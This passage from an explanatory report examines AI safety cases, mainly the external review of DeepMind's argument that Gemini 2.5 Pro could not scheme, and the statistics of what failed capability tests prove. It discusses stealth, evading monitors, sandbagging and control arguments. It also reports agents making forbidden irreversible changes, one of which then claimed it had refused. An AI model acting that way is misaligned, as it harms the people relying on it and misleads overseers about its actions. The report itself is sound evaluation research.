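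Matching the attacker's elicitation is hardest when the attacker is a state, which might fine-tune the model on a private collection of software vulnerabilities that the testers have never seen. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting thresholds low enough to leave room for such improvements in elicitation. They also assume, without offering evidence, that the only important reasons a test would understate an ability are too little effort by testers and deliberate underperformance by the system.

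The template treats each claim as either true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could later attach probabilities. They think the main difficulty for AI safety cases may be knowing when the analysis is complete, for example whether it includes every relevant risk model or enough test set-ups.

### Why confidence should fall near the threshold

In *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a post that accompanied the paper, the AI Security Institute describes the template as a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities. The institute says confidence in the argument should decrease as test results approach the threshold.

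Suppose the threshold is a score of 40%, and two systems fall below it with scores of 5% and 35%. If real attackers could get twice the score that the testers did, the weaker system would reach only 10%, but the stronger one would reach 70%. The threshold may also be in the wrong place. If the true danger point is 30%, only the stronger system is already past it.

The institute also expects more uncertainty about the system itself, including whether it is sandbagging. For a system near the threshold, a developer would need a more complex argument, such as one that combines inability with safeguards against misuse. The developer would still need evidence of inability, because an argument from safeguards must also show that the system is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

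### DeepMind's argument about scheming

DeepMind applied an inability argument to a real model. In 2025 it argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company by covertly pursuing goals that conflicted with its developer's intentions. The argument allows that the model might have such goals, so DeepMind did not have to prove that the model was well-intentioned. It has two main premises:

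1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.

DeepMind argued that an AI would need stealth by comparing AI systems with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. It cited what it called expert consensus to support its claim that an AI would also need situational awareness. It used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness to show that the model lacked both.

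Six people conducted the review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, each spending about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. They then checked its logic, looked for routes to harm, weighed the test results and built counterarguments. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because they thought this would counter the confirmation bias of a developer assessing its own product. Clymer and colleagues had similarly recommended that outside experts write a "risk case" for regulators to consider alongside the developer's safety case.

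The reviewers had limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the project started and had a chance to comment on a draft. They called the tests thoughtful and the decision to publish them commendable. They wrote that, compared with most public justifications for releasing a model, DeepMind's was unusually explicit about its structure, its dependence on tests and some of its weaknesses. DeepMind itself had identified about half of the defeaters on the reviewers' list.

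### Whether severe harm requires stealth

The reviewers looked for cases where people had caused great harm without concealing anything. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In each case, a single bad change got through ordinary controls. The reviewers concluded that DeepMind had not shown that severe harm requires stealth at the level of top humans.

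The Knight Capital example is weaker than the reviewers suggest. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers adopted their own definition, which required losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the financial threshold, though CrowdStrike's outage was large enough to meet the definition.

It is also unclear whether accidents are relevant to a claim about a misaligned AI. The CrowdStrike outage contradicts the claim in DeepMind's diagram, as written, that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". But DeepMind's reasoning was about sabotage. Unlike a careless engineer, who has nothing to hide, a saboteur must choose a harmful change and get it approved without arousing suspicion. Accidents also happen among a huge number of harmless changes, so one disastrous mistake getting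 through does not mean that a particular harmful change probably would.

The accidents still weaken the argument that an AI would need exceptional stealth. If people checking a software change can miss an honest mistake that crashes millions of computers, they could also miss a deliberate change that looks like one. An AI that knew which change to make might then need little skill at concealment, especially if it could try many times. The reviewers also briefly mention Société Générale, the French bank where a trader hid unauthorised trades. This case is a closer parallel than either accident because the concealment was deliberate. The examples refute the sweeping claim about human oversight, but they do not show that an AI without exceptional stealth would be likely to succeed.

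DeepMind's comparison with employees has other problems, several of which DeepMind acknowledged. An AI might write code too complex for its overseers to understand, or have more opportunities to cause harm than any employee. Its overseers might also be less careful, because they have too much AI-written code to check or because strict oversight is expensive. Each of these would reduce how much stealth the AI needs.

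The evidence on situational awareness was also weaker than the phrase "expert consensus" implies. The reviewers found that the two sources cited for its necessity support only the claim that a model needs some situational awareness to scheme deliberately. Neither source establishes the minimum level, and one also discusses ways an AI could go wrong without any situational awareness.

A model also doesn't have to work everything out for itself. Someone might put the relevant information in its prompt, or give it passwords and broad access to company systems. The software around the model might also split a harmful plan into steps that each look innocent. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer gives a coding agent access to systems close to live services, and a colleague approves its changes without noticing that they make an outage more likely. This leads to a widespread failure of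 Google's cloud service. The agent doesn't need stealth or situational awareness in this scenario, though both would help.

This scenario need not involve scheming, so whether it counts against DeepMind's argument depends on what DeepMind claimed. The text of its paper was about harm through scheming, but the main claim in its diagram, that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", covers much more. The reviewers understood the broad wording to be intentional, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. They recommended that DeepMind either narrow the claim or add arguments for the other routes to severe harm.

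The reliance on oversight also raises doubts about whether this is an inability argument. By Clymer and colleagues' definitions, an argument that needs human overseers to stop the system is a control argument, so it should include evidence that the overseers would succeed. The reviewers found no details of who would check the model's work, how quickly they could intervene, or how they would shut the model down.

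The reviewers would also make DeepMind's argument stricter. They think a model might cause harm with stealth alone or situational awareness alone, in which case the developer has to show that the model lacks both. DeepMind tested for both, so the stricter argument would not require a new kind of test, but both sets of results would have to be convincing.

### What the failed tests support

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They used verbal ratings, ranging from strong support to evidence against, instead of publishing numbers, because the necessary estimates were highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

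| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate support | Weak support |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate support | Moderate support |
| The model lacks the ability in deployment | Weak support | Weak support |

The safety case depends on the claims about deployment, which have only weak support. The claim that a model that fails the situational-awareness tests lacks situational awareness was also less well supported than the claim that the stealth tests measure stealth.

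Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the evidence. In one, the model had to carry out a subversive action and cover its tracks. In the other, it had to phrase prohibited content so that an active monitor would miss it. A model with exceptional stealth should have done much better on these two tests than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. A third test involved breaking rules as part of a long-term strategy, so a model might also fail it because of poor planning.

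The reviewers thought the remaining two tests provided weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In one, which tested whether models could sabotage people's decisions, models swayed the decisions undetected 35–56% of the time. The reviewers cautioned that this test measures persuasion more than stealth. The human scores used for comparison came from very few people, and DeepMind advised taking them with "a pinch of salt".

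The eleven situational-awareness tests provide much less evidence than their number suggests. In nine of them, the model had to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool or finding information in logs. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model that gives up too quickly to look for the configuration file will fail all nine for the same reason, so the failures after the first add almost no evidence. These failures could reflect a lack of persistence even if the model knows a good deal about its situation.

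Most of the tests also took place in a single session, whereas a deployed model might learn about its situation gradually, from stored memories or from the instructions and documents people give it. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had mainly tested the model by itself, although the deployed system would include tools, memory and other software. This objection applies less to the situational-awareness tests, which ran the model as an agent on a Linux computer, though not necessarily with the software it would have when deployed.

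Finally, DeepMind acknowledged that sandbagging could have affected the results, but it used no method to prevent or detect it. The reviewers listed the absence of "a proof for lack of sandbagging" among the main gaps, although proof is a demanding standard and they presented no evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro had held back. A model needs some awareness of its situation to underperform strategically, so a model without that awareness is unlikely to be sandbagging. But DeepMind's evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks it comes from the same tests, so relying on it would be circular without other evidence that the model was trying to succeed.

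### A deployment decision or a research exercise

The reviewers judged DeepMind's case by the standards for deploying a system that could cause severe harm, and it plainly falls short of them. They wrote that in established industries such systems typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no known method can demonstrate by testing behaviour alone. They also wanted quantified risk targets, a description of the whole system and evidence about the organisation running it.

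It is unclear whether DeepMind meant the case to meet such a standard. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is the model's published description, cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. If it was research, the missing engineering documents matter much less. The problems with stealth, overlapping tests and sandbagging would still matter, because they affect whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

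The reviewers also saw only what DeepMind had published, so some of the missing material may exist inside the company. They said the gaps reflected the state of the field and were not unique to DeepMind. They meant their counterarguments to show that the case did not justify its conclusion, and did not claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

### Reusing the argument with other safeguards

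In August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* described a team's attempt to reuse DeepMind's argument for a different purpose. Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield worked on both the review and this paper, so the paper is not an independent check on the review's criticisms. The team imagined a company, RobotCorp, that wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots, which work alongside people in factories and laboratories.

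The original argument did not transfer well to customers. It assumed DeepMind's internal oversight, and a customer gets the model without that oversight. RobotCorp also had a lower threshold for harm than the reviewers. They had used a financial threshold of $1 billion, but RobotCorp could not accept a single death or a loss above $10 million, so a model unable to cause a billion-dollar disaster might still write code that injures a factory worker.

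The team therefore kept the inability argument as one of three lines of support and added two kinds of safeguard. Checks on the agent's code would catch harmful changes before they reached the robots. If a harmful change got through, physical limits on the robots, which no software could override, would prevent it from hurting anyone. The team also dropped the assumption that overseeing an AI works as well as overseeing a person. Instead, it assumed that the agent could program as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, and the code checks would have to catch deliberately planted harmful changes under that assumption.

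Many objections that would have defeated the inability argument on its own became less serious, because the controls might prevent harm even if the model could scheme. But nobody had yet built the controls or gathered evidence that they would work. The team changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund development of the controls. It also expected to drop the inability argument from future versions, since including both the argument and the criticisms of it made the case inconsistent.

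The paper concludes that DeepMind's case was really a control case. The researchers still see value in a true inability argument, because customers could rely on one without reproducing the developer's oversight. However, they expect such arguments to stop working for the most capable systems, citing the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents displayed in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. An argument that a model is safe because it is aligned would be just as useful to customers, but the researchers knew of no such safety case. For now, companies that build on these models have to design their own controls and show that those controls work.

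## How much evidence a negative result carries

The reviewers of DeepMind's argument rated its failed tests in words, but testers who can estimate the probabilities involved can calculate how much a negative result should change their minds. Failure at a task is strong evidence that a system is not dangerous if a dangerous system would almost certainly have succeeded, and weak evidence if most dangerous systems would have failed too.

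### Updating on a failed test

A test's sensitivity is the probability that it detects the ability in a system that has it. Its false-alarm rate is the probability that it reports the ability in a system that lacks it, for example because the scoring software accepted a wrong answer. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a system has a dangerous ability, and their test has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among 1,000 such systems, about 200 would have the ability and 800 would not.

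| Sensitivity | Dangerous systems that fail | Harmless systems that fail | Chance that a system that failed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 of 200 | 760 of 800 | 5% |
| 30% | 140 of 200 | 760 of 800 | about 16% |
| 5% | 190 of 200 | 760 of 800 | 20% |

A negative result on the most sensitive test lowers the probability of danger from 20% to 5%. At 30% sensitivity, it lowers the probability only to about 16%. At 5% sensitivity, dangerous and harmless systems test negative equally often, so the result provides no evidence.

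The likelihood ratio expresses this in one number. It is the probability of the result if the system is dangerous, divided by its probability if the system is not. For a failed test:

likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

The ratios for the three tests are 0.21, 0.74 and 1. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of danger after a negative result are the odds before the test multiplied by the test's ratio. If the probability of danger before the first test is 20%, the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 0.21 gives odds of 0.053, or a probability of 5%.

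A test can be much better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. If 200 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, a test that flags 30% of the dangerous systems and 5% of the harmless ones will flag 60 dangerous systems and 40 harmless ones. A positive result therefore raises the probability of danger from 20% to 60%. A negative result lowers it by only roughly four percentage points, to about 16%.

The final probability also depends on how likely the testers thought danger was before the test. If they had thought it as likely as not, a negative result on the most sensitive test would have left a 17% chance of danger. A low final probability can therefore come mostly from prior beliefs. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR judged the risk separately from the reported evidence. It agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a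 weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, but it considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this.

The acceptable probability of danger depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur applies a standard rule from decision theory, under which a developer should release a model only when the odds of danger are at most 1 to 100, or about 1%, if releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. In the example, even the test with 80% sensitivity leaves the probability at five times that limit. A second test of the same quality, with independent errors, would bring it to about 1.1%, still slightly too high.

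### Measuring sensitivity with a positive control

Testers cannot learn how sensitive a test is from a negative result alone, because a system that lacks the ability gets the same score as one whose ability the test missed. They also need to run the test on a positive control, a system known to have the ability. If the test misses the ability in the control, a negative result on a new system provides little reassurance.

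One successful control is only weak evidence that a test is highly sensitive. If the test detects the ability in ten out of ten varied control systems, testers can be 95% confident that its sensitivity for systems of that kind is at least 74%. With one out of one, the lower bound is only 5%. Running the same control many times gives a precise detection rate for that control but does not show whether the test works on systems built differently.

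According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable reference models, but almost none report how often their procedures detect the ability in those models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists appropriate controls and baselines among the things that make an assessment valid. Testers also need systems known to lack the ability, to measure the false-alarm rate. This can be difficult for misuse tests, because someone must first decide which models count as acceptable.

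A control can also be too easy to detect. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats sensitivity as a function of how dangerous the system is. A test might detect a dangerous ability every time in a very strong model but only half the time in a model just past the danger threshold. Testers who used only the strong model as a control would overestimate how well they could detect the ability in the borderline one. The paper treats the danger level implied by a set of tests as a random variable. Testers who knew its distribution could calculate how far the tests understate danger on average, how likely the tests are to miss a system past the threshold, and how much AI progress would occur before the tests detected the crossing.

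The control must also behave like the tested system. If the new model holds back when it recognises a test and the control does not, the measured sensitivity will be too high.

### The zero-count bound

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising medical research, recommends asking, when a study reports no serious side effects, how thorough the methods for detecting them were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Thoroughness corresponds to sensitivity. The number of patients matters because a small study can easily miss a rare side effect, even if its methods would detect every case. AI testers have the same problem when they want to know how often a model does something harmful.

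If each trial independently has probability p of producing the harm, the chance that n trials all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who claimed that none of their patients had died or suffered complications, but only for samples of more than 30 patients. The exact formula is better for very small samples. After five clean trials, it gives an upper bound of 45%, while 3/n gives 60%.

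Even a fairly large test of an AI system can leave a high upper bound on its rate of harmful outputs. If 520 prompts produce no harmful outputs, the upper bound is 0.57% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model would produce about 5,700 harmful outputs in a million similar uses. The true number could be zero, but the test alone cannot rule out 5,700 at that confidence level.

The 95% refers to the reliability of the method. If the true rate were 0.57%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no harm in 520 trials. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.57%, because that probability would depend on what the testers believed beforehand.

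*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much those beliefs can matter, using an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A dye used in medical scans causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new dye has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new dye, twelve times the known risk of the old one, so the result does not show that the new dye is safer. But doctors might reasonably have expected the two dyes to be similar. If they start with an average estimate of 0.15% and are 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%, the 167 cases without a reaction lower their estimate to 0.022% and their 95% limit to 0.11%.

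Starting from "no opinion" doesn't avoid the problem. Several standard ways of representing ignorance usually lead to similar answers, but Winkler and colleagues found that they lead to very different ones when the count is zero. Those that are symmetric around a rate of 50% also imply a 50% chance that more than half of patients will have a serious reaction, which is unrealistic for a new dye.

An AI developer could use an earlier model's record in the same way, but with more caution. A new model may do things its predecessor could not, so the earlier record might be a poor guide to the harms that matter most.

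Treating the upper bound as the true rate can also cause errors in later calculations. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when one colleague's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. The screening test had given about 13,000 correct negative results and no false alarms. The baby's chance of having the disorder was 1.8% if the false-alarm rate was set to the rule of three's upper bound, but 5.3% if it was set to the average estimate based on expert advice and the same record. The upper bound seems cautious, but using it made the danger look smaller. Similarly, a developer who assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate for a safety test may dismiss a positive result too easily.

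### When a clean test can support a claim of safety

Kaur asks how much a clean result should shift belief between two possible harm rates. One rate represents elevated risk and the other acceptable risk. In the main examples the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. For n independent prompts with no harmful output:

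likelihood ratio = [(1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^n

With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, so a clean result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and a tester who began with even odds would still give the higher rate a 43% chance. Clean results become less informative as the harm becomes rarer, because a clean result is then likely at either rate.

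The number of prompts needed to meet a given standard is inversely proportional to the harm's rate. The columns of this table, based on Kaur's calculations, give the elevated harm rate.

| Standard for a clean result | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the elevated rate fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with the elevated rate has less than a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
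| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

For any testing budget, there is therefore a rate of harmful outputs below which even a completely clean result cannot meet the chosen standard. Suppose developers can run at most 100,000 prompts and want a clean result to at least halve the odds that the model has the elevated rate. Kaur calculates that the elevated rate must then be above about 1.4 in 100,000. Below this boundary, no benchmark within the budget can meet the standard, however varied its prompts. Such rates can still matter, since a model at the boundary would produce about 14 harmful outputs in a million uses. Kaur does not claim that any particular chemical, biological or nuclear risk falls below the boundary, because the true rates are largely unknown.

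Using ten times as many prompts would lower the boundary by a factor of ten. Testers can also count borderline answers as harmful, which raises the measured rate, possibly above the boundary. The test then provides more information about borderline answers, but testers would still need to show how those answers relate to the catastrophic harm.

A model can meet one of these standards and still not be safe in the ordinary sense. At the 1% level, the clean result favours a harm rate of 0.5%, which still means one harmful output in every 200 prompts on average. Comparing the elevated rate with a rate of zero would roughly halve the number of prompts needed, but that number would still grow as the harm becomes rarer.

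**Clean results and single failures.** Kaur also calculates when a clean result outweighs one observed failure. With 520 prompts and an acceptable rate of half the elevated one, the formula gives these results:

| Elevated rate | No harmful outputs | One harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Favours the lower rate by a factor of 14 | Favours the lower rate by a factor of 7 |
| 0.2% | Favours the lower rate by a factor of 1.7 | Favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.2 |
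| 0.1% | Favours the lower rate by a factor of 1.3 | Favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.5 |
| 0.01% | Favours the lower rate by a factor of 1.03 | Favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.9 |

A clean result is stronger evidence for safety than one failure is for danger only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. At 0.13% the two results carry equal weight, and above 0.27% a single failure also favours the lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges. For example, testers running 520 prompts would expect about five harmful outputs at a 1% harm rate and between two and three at 0.5%, so seeing just one is evidence for the lower rate.

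This comparison is about how often a model causes harm, not whether it can. If the procedure produces a false finding only 1% of the time, a reproduced finding raises the odds that the model can cause harm by a factor of up to 100. Kaur warns against comparing this factor with those for a clean result, because they measure different things.

**Better procedures instead of more prompts.** The same calculation applies to red teaming, where skilled people or automated systems try to make a model misbehave. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign lowers the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm with a rate of 0.1%. The campaign success rates are illustrative, not measured.

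A high success rate against dangerous models does not by itself make a failure informative. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and also 90% of acceptable ones, its failure provides no evidence about which kind of model it faced. If it succeeds against 85% of acceptable models instead, five failed campaigns together provide less evidence than one failure of the more discriminating campaign. Developers therefore need to report both success rates for readers to interpret a failure.

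Kaur applied these standards to eight widely used safety test suites. At an assumed harm rate of 0.1%, a model has a 59% chance of producing no harmful outputs on AdvBench (520 prompts) and a 73% chance on StrongREJECT (313 prompts). At a harm rate of 1%, seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep this chance below 5%.

Comparing two models is harder. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and another has a rate of 0.5%, the suites have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model. For a common harm with an 8% rate, half of the suites are large enough to reliably detect a 50% reduction.

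The audit used only the number of prompts in each suite, so it does not rank the suites by quality. It assumed harm rates based on sparse published estimates. The suites also measure different things. XSTest, for example, uses 250 safe prompts to check whether models refuse too often. Kaur expects the broad conclusions to hold, namely that the suites are adequate for harms with a rate of about 1% and inadequate at 0.01%, but does not claim the same for the exact percentages. Kaur also says the mathematics is simple and that the boundary would move if someone showed that adaptive attacks can find rare harms much more efficiently than independent prompts.

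### Planning a test to show absence

Developers can use the same reasoning before a test to decide how many trials to run. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, treats a negative claim as a statistical hypothesis test. The developer names a threshold success rate, such as 1%, and assumes that the model succeeds at least that often unless the data make this implausible. If 299 independent trials produce no successes, the developer can reject the assumption at the 5% level. If there is one success, the developer needs 473 trials in total.

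Starting from the assumption that a model is dangerous puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety. Many statistical tests start by assuming no effect, so a small study that finds nothing leaves that assumption in place. When the starting assumption is danger, a small study doesn't overturn it, so a developer can't make a model look safe by testing it less.

A test's power here is its chance of establishing that the rate is below the threshold when it is. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the developer runs 299 trials, with no successes allowed. A model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of passing, but one with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance. A developer that wants to clear models near the threshold therefore needs more trials and a rule that tolerates a few successes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derived exact power curves and applied them to published results. They report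 that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings had too few trials for the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

They also propose a sequential test, which updates the likelihood ratio after each trial and stops when the ratio reaches the limit for either conclusion. When the ability is absent, this test provides the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average. The limits have to be set in advance, because a tester who stops whenever the results look reassuring will wrongly declare abilities absent more than 5% of the time.

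Testing for many abilities also raises the chance of wrongly declaring one absent. If a model has ten dangerous abilities, each exactly at the threshold rate, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of missing at least one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include corrections for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the tests, so with a 1% threshold each of the ten would need 528 clean trials instead of 299. A developer does not need the correction if their only claim is that all ten abilities are absent, and they make it only when every test is clean. If even one ability is present at the threshold rate, that ability's test has at most a 5% chance of being clean.

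### What makes the calculations fail

All these formulas require an accurate count of independent trials, and the trials have to resemble the use the claim covers. Published tests often fail to meet one or both of these conditions.

**Related prompts.** Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and these prompts overlap much as DeepMind's nine configuration-file tests did. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent prompts by dividing the actual number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ measures how similar outcomes are within a group. With groups of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts are then equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean result rises from 0.57% to about 1.9%. Kaur treats this estimate as rough and recommends a statistical model of the grouping for published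 bounds.

Reports do not always contain enough information to make the correction. Kaur cites the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which says that four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Users receive individual responses, but readers can calculate only the rate per prompt. In nine such documents, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact count and an exact total, and none of the documents reported how closely the outcomes were related.

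**Adaptive attempts.** When a red-teamer sends a hundred messages, basing each on the reply to the last, the messages are not independent trials, because a poor initial approach may weaken all the later ones. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, and counts a second only if a different operator, or an automated attacker with a new random seed, starts again without any information from the first. A hundred independent trials with no successes give an upper bound of about 3% on the success rate, but one unsuccessful campaign gives an upper bound of 95% on the rate at which such campaigns succeed. A single campaign can still be good evidence if testers have measured its sensitivity with a positive control.

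**One run per task.** Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, studied AI agents that could change records in a simulated company's customer-service and IT systems. Nine models attempted 20 tasks repeatedly, for 2,128 runs in total. After each run, software compared the database with its original state and recorded damage if the agent had made an irreversible change outside the task's scope. Every run started from the same database, so differences between runs came from the agent.

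No model caused damage on every run of any task. In the 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage in the main group, an average of 80% of runs were clean. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of a task in which it was supposed to wait for a committee's approval. At that rate, an auditor who ran the task once would miss the damage 84% of the time, and would need about 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

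The 80% figure comes from models that Khurdi also used to develop the tasks. In a separate group of three models, single runs missed the damage 57.5% of the time, but only five combinations produced damage, and the study plan required eight for a confirmed result. Five combinations are also too few to show that tasks which always fail are rare, since the zero-count bound on their share of damaging combinations is 45%.

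Khurdi's data show that one clean run is weak evidence about whether an agent will cause damage on a particular task. They do not support the broader conclusion that tests before deployment cannot certify agents of this kind. Repeated runs can put an upper bound on the damage rate for a task, and a single run on each of several hundred independently chosen tasks can bound the average rate across them. Khurdi also designed the tasks to produce damage often but not always, so the results do not show how common such damage is in ordinary work.

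The same experiment showed a scoring problem that more runs would not fix. In 12 of 16 runs of the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change but wrote in its answer that it had refused. A grader who read only the answer would have counted all 12 runs as safe.

A clean result bounds the harm rate only for inputs like those in the test. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real first messages from users of chat models. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' messages. A model could refuse every prompt in the narrow range these benchmarks cover and still behave badly on other inputs.

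That comparison used ordinary conversations. Attackers' messages might resemble the benchmarks much more closely, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them to check against. Kaur thinks building one would be more useful than making existing benchmarks larger.

If testers could try nearly every input, their choice of inputs would hardly matter. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about crime reports. If 99% of a city's people report no burglaries, burglary is very probably rare there, but the same report from 10% is much less convincing. There are far too many possible prompts to test 99% of them, so developers need a separate argument that the tested prompts represent the rest.

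### A trial that found no significant difference

Some participants in human uplift studies succeed without the model, so a negative result usually means that the difference between the groups with and without the model was too small to be statistically significant.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet but not language models. The other could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests switched off. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

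Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that researchers use to deliver genes. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

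Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The observed success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the rate without them or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate.

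The interval is so wide because very few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate observed without models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (its sensitivity to an effect of that size). A non-significant result therefore had a 64% chance of occurring if the odds doubled and, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, a 95% chance if models had no effect. The likelihood ratio is 0.64 divided by 0.95, or about 0.67. Someone who thought the doubling and no effect equally likely before the trial, and who learned only that the result was not significant, should still think there is a 40% chance of the doubling. The exact counts are somewhat more informative, since the group with models did slightly worse.

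Other results from the same trial suggest that language models helped a little. People with access to them did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without access. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked in the last four tasks. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect is positive.

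This estimate uses more of the data than the main comparison, but it deserves less confidence than a planned analysis because the researchers chose the method afterwards. Participants also decided which tasks to attempt, and some tasks became available only after they had completed others, so the effect on each task is hard to separate from these choices. Together, the results fit a modest benefit better than "no uplift", but they do not establish that there was a benefit.

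The trial's main comparison and the later estimate both make an increase of more than about 2.6 times unlikely. The trial was designed to detect an increase from 18.8% to 40.4%, a factor of 2.1, so a relative effect of that size remains possible. The limit on absolute success is tighter. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded, so the 95% interval for their completion rate extends only to about 13%, far below the 40.4% in the plan and the 27% that biology experts and skilled forecasters had predicted.

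These limits apply to novices with mid-2025 models, eight weeks and a stocked laboratory. The work was in some ways easier than a real attempt, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the DNA task was simplified. The study may also have understated what models can contribute, because participants had only four hours of training in using them and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, particularly as models and users improve.

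To support a claim of "no meaningful uplift", a developer would have to state in advance the smallest increase that would matter, then show that the upper limit of the estimated increase is below it. This can require a much bigger trial. If the true completion rate were 6.6% with or without models, researchers would need roughly 2,000 participants to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 1.5-fold increase.

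## Failing a test and lacking the ability

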